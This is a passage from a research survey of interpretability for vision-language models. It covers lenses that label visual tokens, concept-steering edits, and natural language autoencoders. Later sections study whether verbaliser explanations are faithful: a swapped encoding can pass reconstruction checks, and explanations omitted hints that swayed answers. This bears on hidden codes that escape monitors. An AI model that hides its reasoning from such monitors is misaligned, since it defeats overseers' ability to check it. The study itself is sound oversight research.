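Simple projectors can connect vision models to language models, which is hard to explain if image and text representations have nothing in common. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single linear map was enough for captioning and answering questions. The projector that gave GLM-5.2 its vision was also tiny compared with the language model. But a projector learns from pairs of images and text, and it can stretch some directions and discard others, so it can work if the representations share only a part that is large enough to be useful. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the overlap they measured, out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models.

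A rotation is a much stricter map because it keeps all lengths and angles. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed for each word the direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce it, much like the "cat" direction in GLM-5.2. They used 1,446 words, not including "elephant" or "dog", to fit a rotation from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, to the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B. They then subtracted Llama's "dog" direction from its "elephant" direction, rotated the result, and added it to the patches of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL answered "elephant".

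The method also worked with image classifiers never trained on text, so joint training on images and captions cannot be the only source of the match. This result is the best evidence for a common structure, because the map was fitted on different words from those tested and still changed the model's behavior. However, the evidence concerns everyday objects, and Koepke and colleagues would also expect agreement on those categories.

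Some continuous properties, such as colour, may match as well. Huh and colleagues found that arranging colours by how often they occur together in images gives roughly the same layout as arranging colour words by how often they occur together in text, and that this layout resembles the one people perceive.

The training method may matter more than model size. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) proved in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that models trained separately on images and text learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided that both learn by relating different observations of the same state of the world. Ordinary next-word prediction does not meet this condition well. Their text model of 109 million parameters, trained to meet it more closely, had an overlap of 0.184 with a vision model, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B. The smaller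 model's training texts came from web images, which may also have increased its overlap.

### Whether language is the destination

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, propose that models of other kinds of data converge towards the structure of language in particular. Mutual overlap cannot test this because it gives the same score in both directions, so they used a measure whose score can depend on direction. It finds an image-caption pair's nearest neighbours by caption, then finds those neighbours' nearest neighbours by image, and checks whether the original pair is among them. This succeeded 57.7% of the time when starting with captions and 56.6% when starting with images, averaged over 22 vision models and 29 language models.

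The difference of about one percentage point had the same sign in 83% of the model pairs. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as vision moving towards language, but a simpler explanation is that captions form tighter clusters than images in these models. Their own experiments with artificial data show that tighter clusters are enough to produce such a difference. The difference also did not grow with model size, although one would expect it to if larger vision models were getting closer to language. The image-text comparison used the same small set of 1,024 pairs, so it has the weakness that Koepke and colleagues identified.

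### Why matching images and captions lie apart

In CLIP and similar two-encoder models, training explicitly brings each image close to its caption. Images and captions nevertheless occupy separate regions of the shared space, which researchers call the modality gap. A small example shows how a model can match captions correctly in spite of it. Let the first two numbers of each vector stand for dog and cat, and let the last two mark photographs and captions:

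$$\begin{aligned}
\text{dog photo} &= (1, 0, 2, 0) & \text{dog caption} &= (1, 0, 0, 2) \\
\text{cat photo} &= (0, 1, 2, 0) & \text{cat caption} &= (0, 1, 0, 2)
\end{aligned}$$

The dog photo has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the cat photo and 0.2 with its own caption. Its similarity with the cat caption is 0, so a model choosing between the two captions still picks the right one. Deleting the last two numbers from each vector closes the gap, raising the dog photo's similarity with its own caption to 1 and leaving its similarity with the cat caption at 0.

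Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, found something similar in six real models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. They trained sparse autoencoders on the models' image and caption vectors, with a small added reward for using the same features on an image and its caption. Most of the features were active for both and stood for things like objects, colours and actions. A few very strong features were active only for images or only for captions. Some of these responded to badly cropped images, for example, and others to patterns of names in text.

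The shared features carried almost all of the alignment between images and captions, and the single-modality features accounted for the gap between image vectors and caption vectors. When the researchers removed these single-modality features, the two groups of vectors merged almost completely. Five of the six models remained about as good at finding the right match, with recall changing by no more than about 0.02, but recall changed by 0.125 in the smaller version of CLIP. An older remedy, which shifts the averages of the two groups together, left them clearly separate and made matching worse.

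This clean division depends partly on the added reward. Ordinary sparse autoencoders reconstructed the vectors about equally well, but some of their single-modality features also carried shared information. In tests on artificial data, the reward did not create shared features where none existed, so the division is less likely to be an artefact. The features reproduced 74% to 89% of the variance in the vectors, and the division does not describe the rest. Nobody has yet shown that the division holds for models that generate text.

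A simpler way to sort features is the Modality Dominance Score, which Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*. For feature $d$ and $M$ image-caption pairs, it averages the image's share of the activity:

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}|}{|z^{(d)}_{\text{img},i}| + |z^{(d)}_{\text{txt},i}|}$$

If a feature's activity is 3 for an image and 1 for its caption, that pair contributes 0.75 to the feature's score. Features that score more than one standard deviation above the average count as image-dominant, those more than one standard deviation below it count as text-dominant, and the rest count as shared. In Yan and colleagues' examples, one image-dominant feature responded to repeated patterns and another to ocean-blue objects. Text-dominant features responded to happy couples and strong emotion,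 and shared features responded to outdoor scenes and physical activities.

The examples are plausible, but the score is a weak guide to what a feature does. The cut-offs are relative to each model's own average, so nearly any model will have features in the outer groups. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, an anonymous conference submission, tested the groups by removing them from a version of CLIP. Removing the image-dominant features lowered image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, while removing the same number of random features lowered it to 75.7%, a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. For text the difference was 1.0 point. The paper describes most of CLIP's features as shared, but only 44 of 1,024 count as shared in its removal test.

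### What should survive translation

With this kind of partial overlap, the representation of a dog should translate into "dog" more reliably than into the dog's exact pose or coat shade. Some pictures should also translate better than others. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), alignment between vision and language models was up to twice as high for images that different vision models represented similarly as for images they represented differently.

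A fluent translation could hide which details come from structure that images and text share. If a method returns "a brown dog lying on the grass", the word "dog" may come from that shared structure, while "lying" comes from a caption that happened to be close. Each detail therefore needs its own check against the picture. Nearly all of these studies compare one vector per image with one per caption, not individual visual tokens, so they don't show how much detail survives in a working VLM.

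## Labelling visual tokens with the nearest words

The simplest way to label a single visual token is to look up the words whose vectors lie closest to it. Researchers call this kind of method a lens. A lens usually needs no training, because it compares the token with vectors that the language model already produces. It always returns a label, even if the label doesn't fit, so the results depend heavily on which vectors it compares the token with and how it scores them.

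### One algorithm, three sets of vectors

Krojer and colleagues show that the common lenses are versions of one algorithm. It takes the representation $h$ of a visual token and a list of reference vectors $r_1, r_2, \dots$, each of which has a label:

1. Compute a score $s_j = f(h, r_j)$ for every reference vector.
2. Keep the $k$ vectors with the highest scores.
3. Return their labels.

| Lens | Reference vectors | Score |
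|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | Input embeddings of single tokens | Cosine similarity |
| Logit lens | Output embeddings, which the model uses after its last layer to score each possible next token | Inner product |
| LatentLens | Vectors from inside the model while it processes words in whole sentences | Cosine similarity |

The choice of score can change the label. Suppose $h = (3, 4, 0)$, and the reference vectors are $(2, 1, 2)$ for "the" and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ for "clock". The inner products are

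$$h \cdot r_{\text{the}} = 6 + 4 + 0 = 10, \qquad h \cdot r_{\text{clock}} = 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5,$$

so "the" wins. Dividing by the vectors' lengths (5 for $h$, 3 for "the" and 1 for "clock") gives cosine similarities of $10/15 = 0.67$ for "the" and $5/5 = 1.0$ for "clock". The vector for "clock" points in exactly the same direction as $h$, and "the" wins by inner product only because its vector is longer.

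Real lenses also return uninformative words like "the". In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens labelled image patches in the late layers of a VLM with commas and words such as "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component that the visual tokens shared with text in general, the lens labelled the same patches "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck". These are selected examples. The uninformative labels came from the shared component, not from the length of the reference vectors. The information about the bench was already there before the correction, but the lens did not show it.

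### The older lenses

Researchers first used the logit lens on text-only models, where the vector at each position gradually turns into a prediction of the next word. Even in these models, it can fail in early layers. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Image positions seem harder to read this way, because the usual training loss does not score the model's predictions there.

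The logit lens nevertheless works on some visual tokens. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tried it on LLaVA-1.5 with 170 photographs that each contained a large object. At the best layer for each photograph, the top label was the name of the object's category for 23.7% of the object's patches. The figure was 6.5% for Qwen2-VL-2B. The test is strict because a more specific label counts as a failure. For example, patches of one patterned sweater gave "diam", probably the start of "diamond".

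The best layers were usually late, around layer 26 of 33 in LLaVA-1.5. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives a consistent example, in which patches of a plate produced "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward.

These labels reflect the image. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) used the logit lens to compare the probability of a patch's own label with that of a randomly assigned one. In LLaVA, the random labels had probabilities close to zero, and the correct labels had much higher probabilities.

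A label can also fit a token whose information doesn't affect the model's answer. Neo and colleagues found number words at background patches in a photograph of apples, which may have been a count of the apples. Removing the information in those tokens did not change the model's description.

Input embeddings do badly on a strict test too. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) checked whether an object's label was among the five words closest to each of the object's tokens. It was for only about 2% of the tokens at the input to the language model, and for about 10% after the seventh layer.

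Some visual tokens may not depend on the image, in which case no choice of reference vectors will give them labels that describe it. Fan and colleagues report that about 40% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 are nearly the same whatever the image shows. One group of these tokens lies closest to the word fragment "jav". Deleting the largest group, about 30% of all tokens, raised the model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while deleting the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

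### Words in context

A word's input embedding is the same wherever the word occurs, but inside the language model its vector also picks up information from the words before it. In "stone tower with gold clocks", the vector for "clocks" contains information about the tower. The vector for an image patch of a clock tower might be closer to that vector than to the input embedding of "clocks".

LatentLens uses these contextual vectors as its references. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million short captions through each language model. The captions came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people described individual regions. For each vocabulary token, the researchers stored up to 20 vectors at each of eight layers. Given a visual token, LatentLens searches all eight layers for the most similar vectors and returns the matching words with the captions they came from.

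The researchers tested the three lenses on 15 VLMs. They built nine of these by pairing three language models with three vision encoders and training only the projector. The other six were existing models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For a sample of patches at each layer, they gave GPT-5 the image with a box around the patch, along with the five closest words, and asked whether any of the words fitted.

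The researchers labelled 1,020 cases by hand to check the GPT-5 judge, which agreed with their labels on 84.4%. Chance alone would produce about 51% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that was reached, is therefore about $(0.844 - 0.51)/(1 - 0.51) = 0.68$.

By this measure, LatentLens gave a fitting label for 68% of visual tokens, averaged over all models and layers, compared with 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for the logit lens. The logit lens did worst in early layers, where it stayed below 25% for all nine purpose-built models, but it reached 60% to 80% in the late layers of those based on the language model OLMo. LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% across all layers of the nine models.

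The logit lens can also mislabel pictures of printed words, because output embeddings represent what comes next, which may differ from what is in the patch. For a patch showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which are plausible continuations of "couch".

The tuned lens is meant to improve the logit lens by training a small correction for each layer to match the model's final output. Krojer and colleagues trained it on visual tokens for four of their models. It slightly raised the share of fitting labels for one model and lowered it for the other three, probably because the final output at image positions is untrained and therefore a poor target.

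On two of the larger existing models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, LatentLens found fitting labels for only 33% to 35% of visual tokens. In November 2026 Krojer and colleagues traced the worst drops to "hub neighbours", a few text vectors that were the closest match for most visual tokens regardless of the image. They rescaled the visual and text vectors separately so that each dimension had the same average and spread. This removed the hubs, and the share of fitting labels then stayed at roughly 50% to 80% across all layers. The models and images were unchanged, so many of the tokens that had looked uninterpretable did have fitting labels, which the original method had missed.

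### Why early visual tokens match middle-layer text

Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens entering the language model resemble words that have already passed through several of its layers. When OLMo-7B was combined with the SigLIP encoder, most of the closest matches for visual tokens at the input were text representations from layer 8. For Qwen2-7B with the same encoder, the closest matches came from layer 16, whichever layer the visual token was taken from. All six existing models showed a similar jump to later text layers.

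This is probably because the vision encoder has already added context to each image patch, as a language model's early layers do for each word. Visual tokens therefore change less than words inside the language model. In the purpose-built models, the cosine similarity between visual tokens and their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for words it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Visual tokens changed much more in Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images.

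Fan and colleagues provide independent evidence by retraining LLaVA-1.5 so that visual tokens skipped the early layers and entered the language model at layer 5. The retrained model's average benchmark score was 53.3, compared with 52.7 for the original. When the tokens entered at layer 10 instead, the average fell to 51.3. The layer 5 result shows that a model can learn to do without early processing of visual tokens, although the original model may still have made some use of it.

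Visual tokens from DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, were about as easy to label as those from CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on images paired with text. With Llama-3-8B, LatentLens found fitting labels for 77.4% of visual tokens from DINOv2 and 62.3% of those from SigLIP. This gives some support to the idea that vision models and language models organise their representations in similar ways.

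However, the projector had still learned from captions. Krojer and colleagues also trained a projector, with CLIP as the encoder, only to help answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. With this projector, the share of fitting labels fell from 72.3% to 38.1%, and the labels that still fitted were mostly a few generic words such as "upper" and "background".

Readable tokens also do not guarantee good descriptions. On a scale from 1 to 10, captions from the DINOv2 models scored 4.3 to 4.5, while those from the CLIP and SigLIP models scored 6.6 to 7.1.

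### How generous the measure is

The 68% figure depends on a lenient definition of a fitting label. Only one of the five words has to fit, and the box shown to the judge includes the eight patches around the one being tested. A word also counts if it names something elsewhere in the image or a related idea, such as "driving" for a patch of a car. About two thirds of the fitting words named something visible in the box.

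Accepting a match when any one of the five closest words fits makes accidental matches much more likely. If a random word had a 10% chance of fitting, the chance that at least one of five independent words fitted would be $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the five closest words are often similar and tend to fit or fail together.

Two of the researchers' experiments give a rough idea of the chance level. After 100 of the 12,000 training steps, when the projector had learned almost nothing, LatentLens found fitting labels for 11.7% of visual tokens, so accidental matches are fairly rare when the vectors have little connection with language. The chance level looks higher for the projector trained on "top" and "bottom", where generic words were enough to satisfy the judge for 38.1% of tokens.

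A more direct test would show labels from a different image to the judge, but Krojer and colleagues report no such control for LatentLens. The judge applied the same rules to all three lenses, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the 68% itself. But the comparison may still favour LatentLens somewhat, because all its labels come from descriptions of photographs, whereas the other two lenses can return any item in the model's vocabulary, including word fragments and computer code.

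LatentLens can return only what its captions contain. Nouns made up 45% to 50% of the labels, and words for shape or texture made up less than 1%. Krojer and colleagues say the high share of nouns may come partly from Visual Genome, whose captions mostly describe objects. The visual tokens may therefore contain more information about texture than the labels show.

The score is also not very sensitive to how precise the labels are. In three of the models, using only 1% of the stored vectors left far fewer contexts to choose from, but lowered the share of fitting labels only from 71.6% to 67.3%. In another test, the researchers used GPT-4o to write new captions for 20 visual tokens and kept the ones that matched best. This produced a closer match for 17 of the tokens. For one patch of a building, the caption changed from "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof" to "grand arched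 beige building".

The researchers showed GPT-5 only the matched words, because they had found that whole captions distracted it. The captions that LatentLens returns therefore need separate checking. The researchers themselves examined 50 cases in which the matched word was fitting, and judged that the caption improved the description in 64% of them and was misleading in 8%.

### Borrowing the parts that read text

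A lens can use the parts of a model that already turn images into words, instead of comparing visual tokens with a list of vectors. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts that read printed text. Attention in each layer is split into heads, each of which selects positions to read from and copies a transformed version of what it finds there.

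The researchers placed random English words on photographs and asked four VLMs to transcribe them. They applied the logit lens to the output of every head and ranked the heads by how much probability they gave to the correct word. When they replaced the output of the top 10% of heads with its average value, the models could no longer transcribe the words. Doing the same to as many randomly chosen heads from late layers impaired transcription less.

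These heads also work on images. When Feucht and colleagues forced the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model produced the word "feathers", and when they forced the heads to attend to a branch instead, it produced "branch".

To avoid running the model again for every patch, they combined the heads into a single matrix:

$$L = \sum_{m} W_O^{(m)} W_V^{(m)}$$

For each selected head $m$, the matrix $W_V^{(m)}$ extracts information from the vector the head reads, and $W_O^{(m)}$ maps the result back into the residual stream. Multiplying a visual token's representation $h$ by $L$ gives approximately what all the selected heads would write if they attended only to that token. Applying the logit lens to $Lh$ gives words. This worked even for visual tokens at the input of the language model, where the ordinary logit lens returned mostly noise.

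Feucht and colleagues compared their lens with random heads and the ordinary logit lens. One test measured how well each method picked out the patches that contained a given object. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap with the correct patches was 0.190 for the new lens, 0.167 for random heads and 0.161 for the logit lens, where 1 would be perfect. The new lens had a larger advantage in telling whether the object was anywhere in the image. It separated images with and without the object almost perfectly at every layer, so it is better at detecting objects than at locating them.

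With the same kind of GPT-5 judge, the new lens scored about the same as LatentLens on three of the four models and 40.5 percentage points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. That is one of the models where hub neighbours had lowered LatentLens's score, so much of the gain may disappear against the corrected version of LatentLens.

### Turning an ant into an iPod

Feucht and colleagues also used the matrix in reverse, to test whether the directions it reads affect what a model writes. They started from the output embedding of a word, such as "ant", and used an approximate inverse of $L$ to find a direction $v_{\text{ant}}$ in the visual tokens that the heads would turn into that word. They did the same for "iPod". They then changed the representation at every image position and every layer:

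$$h' = h - \lambda\, v_{\text{ant}} + \alpha \lambda\, v_{\text{iPod}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{h \cdot v_{\text{ant}}}{\lVert v_{\text{ant}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the amount of the "ant" direction in the token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the replacement. If $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = 4$, the edit removes 2 units of "ant" and adds 8 units of "iPod". A background patch with almost no "ant" barely changes.

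After this edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described a photograph of an ant as an iPod resting on a green plant stem. In a second photograph, the researchers replaced "tractor" with "revolver", and Qwen3-VL-8B described a revolver modified to look like a full-sized classic car but still mentioned the wheels and the licence plate.

Across 256 photographs with randomly chosen replacements, these edits worked better than edits that used the output embeddings directly. They worked best when the new concept was made stronger than the old one had been. The researchers suggest that the tokens still held information about the original object that the edit had missed. The experiments covered only the two Qwen3-VL models.

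The descriptions support this. The model described the iPod as having the ant's glossy, reddish-brown surface, and when the researchers replaced "hare" with "cucumber" in a picture of a snowshoe hare, it called the subject a "Snowshoe cucumber". The edited direction seems to carry the object's name, while much of its appearance is stored elsewhere. The edits are good evidence that the model uses the name, but it may also use other information.

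### Training a model to fit the lens

Developers can also train a model so that a chosen lens gives better labels. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, added a second loss to ordinary training on text. If a photograph contains a cat with a box drawn around it, the added loss is

$$-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\ \text{inside}} \log p_i(\text{cat}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\ \text{outside}} \log\big(1 - p_i(\text{cat})\big)$$

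where $p_i(\text{cat})$ is the probability that the logit lens gives to "cat" at patch $i$ in the last layer. The loss falls when patches inside the box give "cat" a high probability and patches outside it give "cat" a low one.

The researchers compared this with ordinary training on the same data. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the overlap between the region picked out by the logit lens and the object named in a phrase rose from 65.1% to 71.2% on one standard dataset. The model's accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object was present also rose, from 90.5% to 93.9%, while its score on general questions about images barely changed.

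The clearer maps are weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answers. The added loss applies to the last layer, so no later layer can use that layer's vectors at image positions. The label "cat" at those positions therefore can't directly influence the answer. Training may have improved earlier layers that the answer depends on, which would explain the gain in accuracy. But the model was trained to produce good logit lens results, so those results are no longer independent evidence of what it uses.

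### What a fitting label leaves out

One visual token can hold several facts. Fan and colleagues made test images with an object drawn to fit inside a single patch, then asked a VLM about the object's identity, colour and number. The model recognised only six objects, but for five of those it also gave the right colour and number. A lens that returned only the object's name would have missed the colour and number.

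Several labels can also fit the same token equally well. When Krojer and colleagues retrained a projector from a different random starting point, on average half of each token's five closest words changed, but the share of tokens with a fitting label changed by only 0.4 percentage points. For one patch, the closest words included "building", "facade" and "mansion". None of these words gives the patch's position in the picture. Kitano and colleagues found that information in visual tokens by component analysis, without using words.

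## Training a model to describe or draw a representation

A language model trained to write about representations, called an activation verbaliser, can produce whole sentences instead of the stored labels that a lens returns. It could report an object together with its colour and number, but it can also write fluent sentences about things that the representation does not contain. Most tests of verbalisers have used text-only models, so most of the evidence below concerns representations of conversations and documents.

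### Turning a vector into text and back

Nobody has a list of correct descriptions to train a verbaliser on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for one. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, adds two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The model under study processes some text, and the researchers save its residual stream vector $h$ at one token and one layer, rescaled to length 1.
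2. The verbaliser, a copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt in which $h$ replaces the embedding of one token. It writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that keeps only the layers up to the one where $h$ came from, reads $z$ and outputs a vector $\hat{h}(z)$.

Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one:

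$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

If $h = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\hat{h} = (0.8, 0.6)$, the squared distance between them is $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with that of always guessing the average vector. If that guess had a loss of 0.4, a loss of 0.08 would mean that the model explains $1 - 0.08/0.4 = 0.8$ of the variance.

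The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations more probable if they lead to better reconstructions.

The loss does not require the explanations to be readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each token. They later penalized the verbaliser for drifting from this starting point. Training on the summaries alone usually brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8.

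### Asking questions about a vector

An activation oracle answers questions about a vector, and its training uses questions with known answers. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes the usual design. The prompt contains a placeholder token followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, the vector $r$ at the placeholder becomes

$$r' = r + \lVert r \rVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

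If $r$ has length 10 and $h$ has length 200, this adds a vector of length 10 in the direction of $h$. The training questions are about, for example, a hidden instruction the model had received or the words before and after the token. Researchers know the answers because they have the original text.

An investigator can ask an oracle directly about a property. But oracles are trained only on properties that researchers can label, and the question may suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained some of their verbalisers as oracles, simply rewording a question raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. One oracle, when asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names.

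### Describing an image before it is finished

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, built an oracle for a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 28 steps and trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21. A small network compressed the vectors for all the image patches into 64 vectors, and the language model Llama-3.1-8B took these as input. The training data came from 500,000 generated images, with five questions and answers about each finished image.

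Some questions were about details that the user's prompt did not specify. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question was about the letter's colour, and the correct answer was dark green.

On 1,000 new images, the oracle did better than versions given no activations or activations from other images, so it was using information specific to each image. It also did better than a vision-language model given the generator's current estimate of the finished picture, especially at step 6, when many details were still blurred. The oracle had been trained specifically for this task, which probably explains part of its lead.

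Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, while textures, clothing and colours became more readable later. The oracle can answer correctly before the generator has settled a detail, for example by inferring a likely colour from the kind of object. When it answers incorrectly, the information may have been missing or the oracle may have failed to read it.

Yamamoto and colleagues also tested whether the oracle reads directions that affect the image. They adjusted the generator until the oracle gave a chosen answer, such as "pencil" for the medium. With the smallest permitted change to the images, the chosen attribute appeared in 40.6% of them, compared with 16.8% for an existing editing method. These results come from one image generator, and a language model judged them with no human check.

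### Drawing the concept behind an answer

A model can also describe a representation by drawing it. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, studied unified models, which generate both text and images. Their method, the V-Lens, takes the vector of one word and adjusts it to match the usual average and spread of the layer where it will be inserted. The vector then replaces the word "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", and the model itself draws the result, so no extra decoder needs training.

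Braun and colleagues asked the models on which continent the biggest land animal lives. The models answered "Africa", and the vector for "animal" produced a picture of an elephant, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word "elephant". In a test with up to 16 such questions, the pictures showed the unnamed concept for at least two thirds of the correctly answered questions in all five models. The logit lens and two related text lenses listed the concept's name among their top ten words for at most four questions per model. On a larger set of questions, success averaged 33% across three models, compared with 3% when the models drew the word without its context.

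A model may represent a concept even if it fails to draw it. Three of the models often answered correctly when asked what "it" referred to in texts such as "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it." Yet the vectors for "it" produced the right object in both texts for only 2% to 11% of text pairs. After the researchers trained the models to produce vectors that gave the right pictures, success rose to 86–94%. That training changed the vectors, so the later pictures are weak evidence about what the original vectors contained.

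A successful picture can also mislead, because the generator adds details that may not be in the vector. It will give an elephant a pose, a skin colour and a background even if the vector contains only "elephant". Braun and colleagues had their judges identify the main subject and ignore background objects, so the results provide little evidence about the other details. The vectors also came from words, so the experiments do not test how well the method would work on visual tokens.

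### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

Suppose an NLA's verbaliser writes "a red apple" for some vector, and the reconstructor rebuilds the vector well from those words. Now change both parts. The new verbaliser exchanges "red" and "green" in everything it writes, and the new reconstructor exchanges them back before it does anything else:

- **Original pair:** $h \rightarrow$ "a red apple" $\rightarrow \hat{h}$
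- **Changed pair:** $h \rightarrow$ "a green apple" $\rightarrow$ "a red apple" $\rightarrow \hat{h}$

The rebuilt vector is the same, so the loss is the same, but a person reading the explanation now believes that the apple is green.

Denamganaï proved this for any reversible relabelling of texts. If $V$ is the verbaliser, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ the relabelling, then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

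where $\circ$ means applying the function on the right first. Any score that depends only on the full trip from vector to text and back must therefore be equal for the two pairs. A reader's accuracy can differ between them, because it depends on whether the reader and the verbaliser use words in the same way.

The proof shows that the score cannot rule out such a swap, but not that swaps are common. Because training starts from English summaries, a wholesale change of meaning is unlikely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, reordering them and translating them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. A consistent colour swap could still pass these tests if the reconstructor treated "green" as red in any wording or language.

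An experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, which Denamganaï cites, shows that an NLA's explanations can be much less plausible with little loss in reconstruction. They started one NLA from deliberately implausible explanations. It ended up explaining 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

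In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that a text can contain enough information to pick out a vector without correctly describing what the vector does. A library's shelf mark, for instance, identifies a book without describing its plot.

### Telling true accounts from close false ones

Denamganaï also tested what readers can learn from the explanations of two released NLAs, for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The test used 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma, with one vector from near the end of each. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, then made up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another language model, the judge, read the NLA's explanation and chose the account that matched it.

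The basic score is the average share of rivals that rank below the true account, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. However, the rivals are edited copies of the true account, so a judge can sometimes spot the original without any evidence. To measure this, Denamganaï gave the judge an explanation from a different conversation and called the resulting score the floor. The gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right explanation covers:

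$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

With Qwen's explanations, the judge scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, which is about 12% of the possible gain above the floor ($0.052/0.437$). With Gemma's explanations, the gain was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was 92% to 100%. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation a vector came from. The same judge scored 0.857 with Qwen's explanations when the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations.

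The verbaliser may not be the only cause of the low gains. One vector may not hold every detail of a conversation, and a simple probe on Qwen's vectors gained only 17%, or 5% when the true account was reworded. The near-perfect result for the transcript is also partly due to selection, because Denamganaï kept only rival accounts that a model reading the transcript had rejected.

A second experiment distinguishes more clearly between the information in the vector and the information in the explanation. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. Denamganaï ran each question again without the hint to find out whether it had changed the answer. A probe on the vector just before the answer could partly predict whether the hint had mattered, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. But none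 of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no reader of the explanations gained more than 8%. The NLA left out information that was in the vector, although an explanation of a different token might have included it.

An activation oracle did no better on the hint questions. On the conversations, the judge gained 19% from the oracle's answers. Denamganaï asked the oracle only for a generic description of the text, at a layer it wasn't trained on, so a more specific question might have worked better.

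### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain confabulations, fluent claims that do not match the text the model was processing. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text was about Korean historical records, and the explanation named a particular source that the text did not mention. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

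The training objective can reward invented details, because a description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty may still lead the reconstructor to roughly the right vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims usually worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

One group found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. In the four released NLAs that Lek and colleagues tested, the source text did not support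 76% to 93% of the claims. Some of these claims could still be right about the model, because a correct claim about what it was going to write next might have no support in the text so far.

A language model given one of these explanations and ten possible continuations of the text picked the right continuation 97% to 99% of the time. An explanation can therefore contain a lot of information even if most of its individual claims are unreliable.

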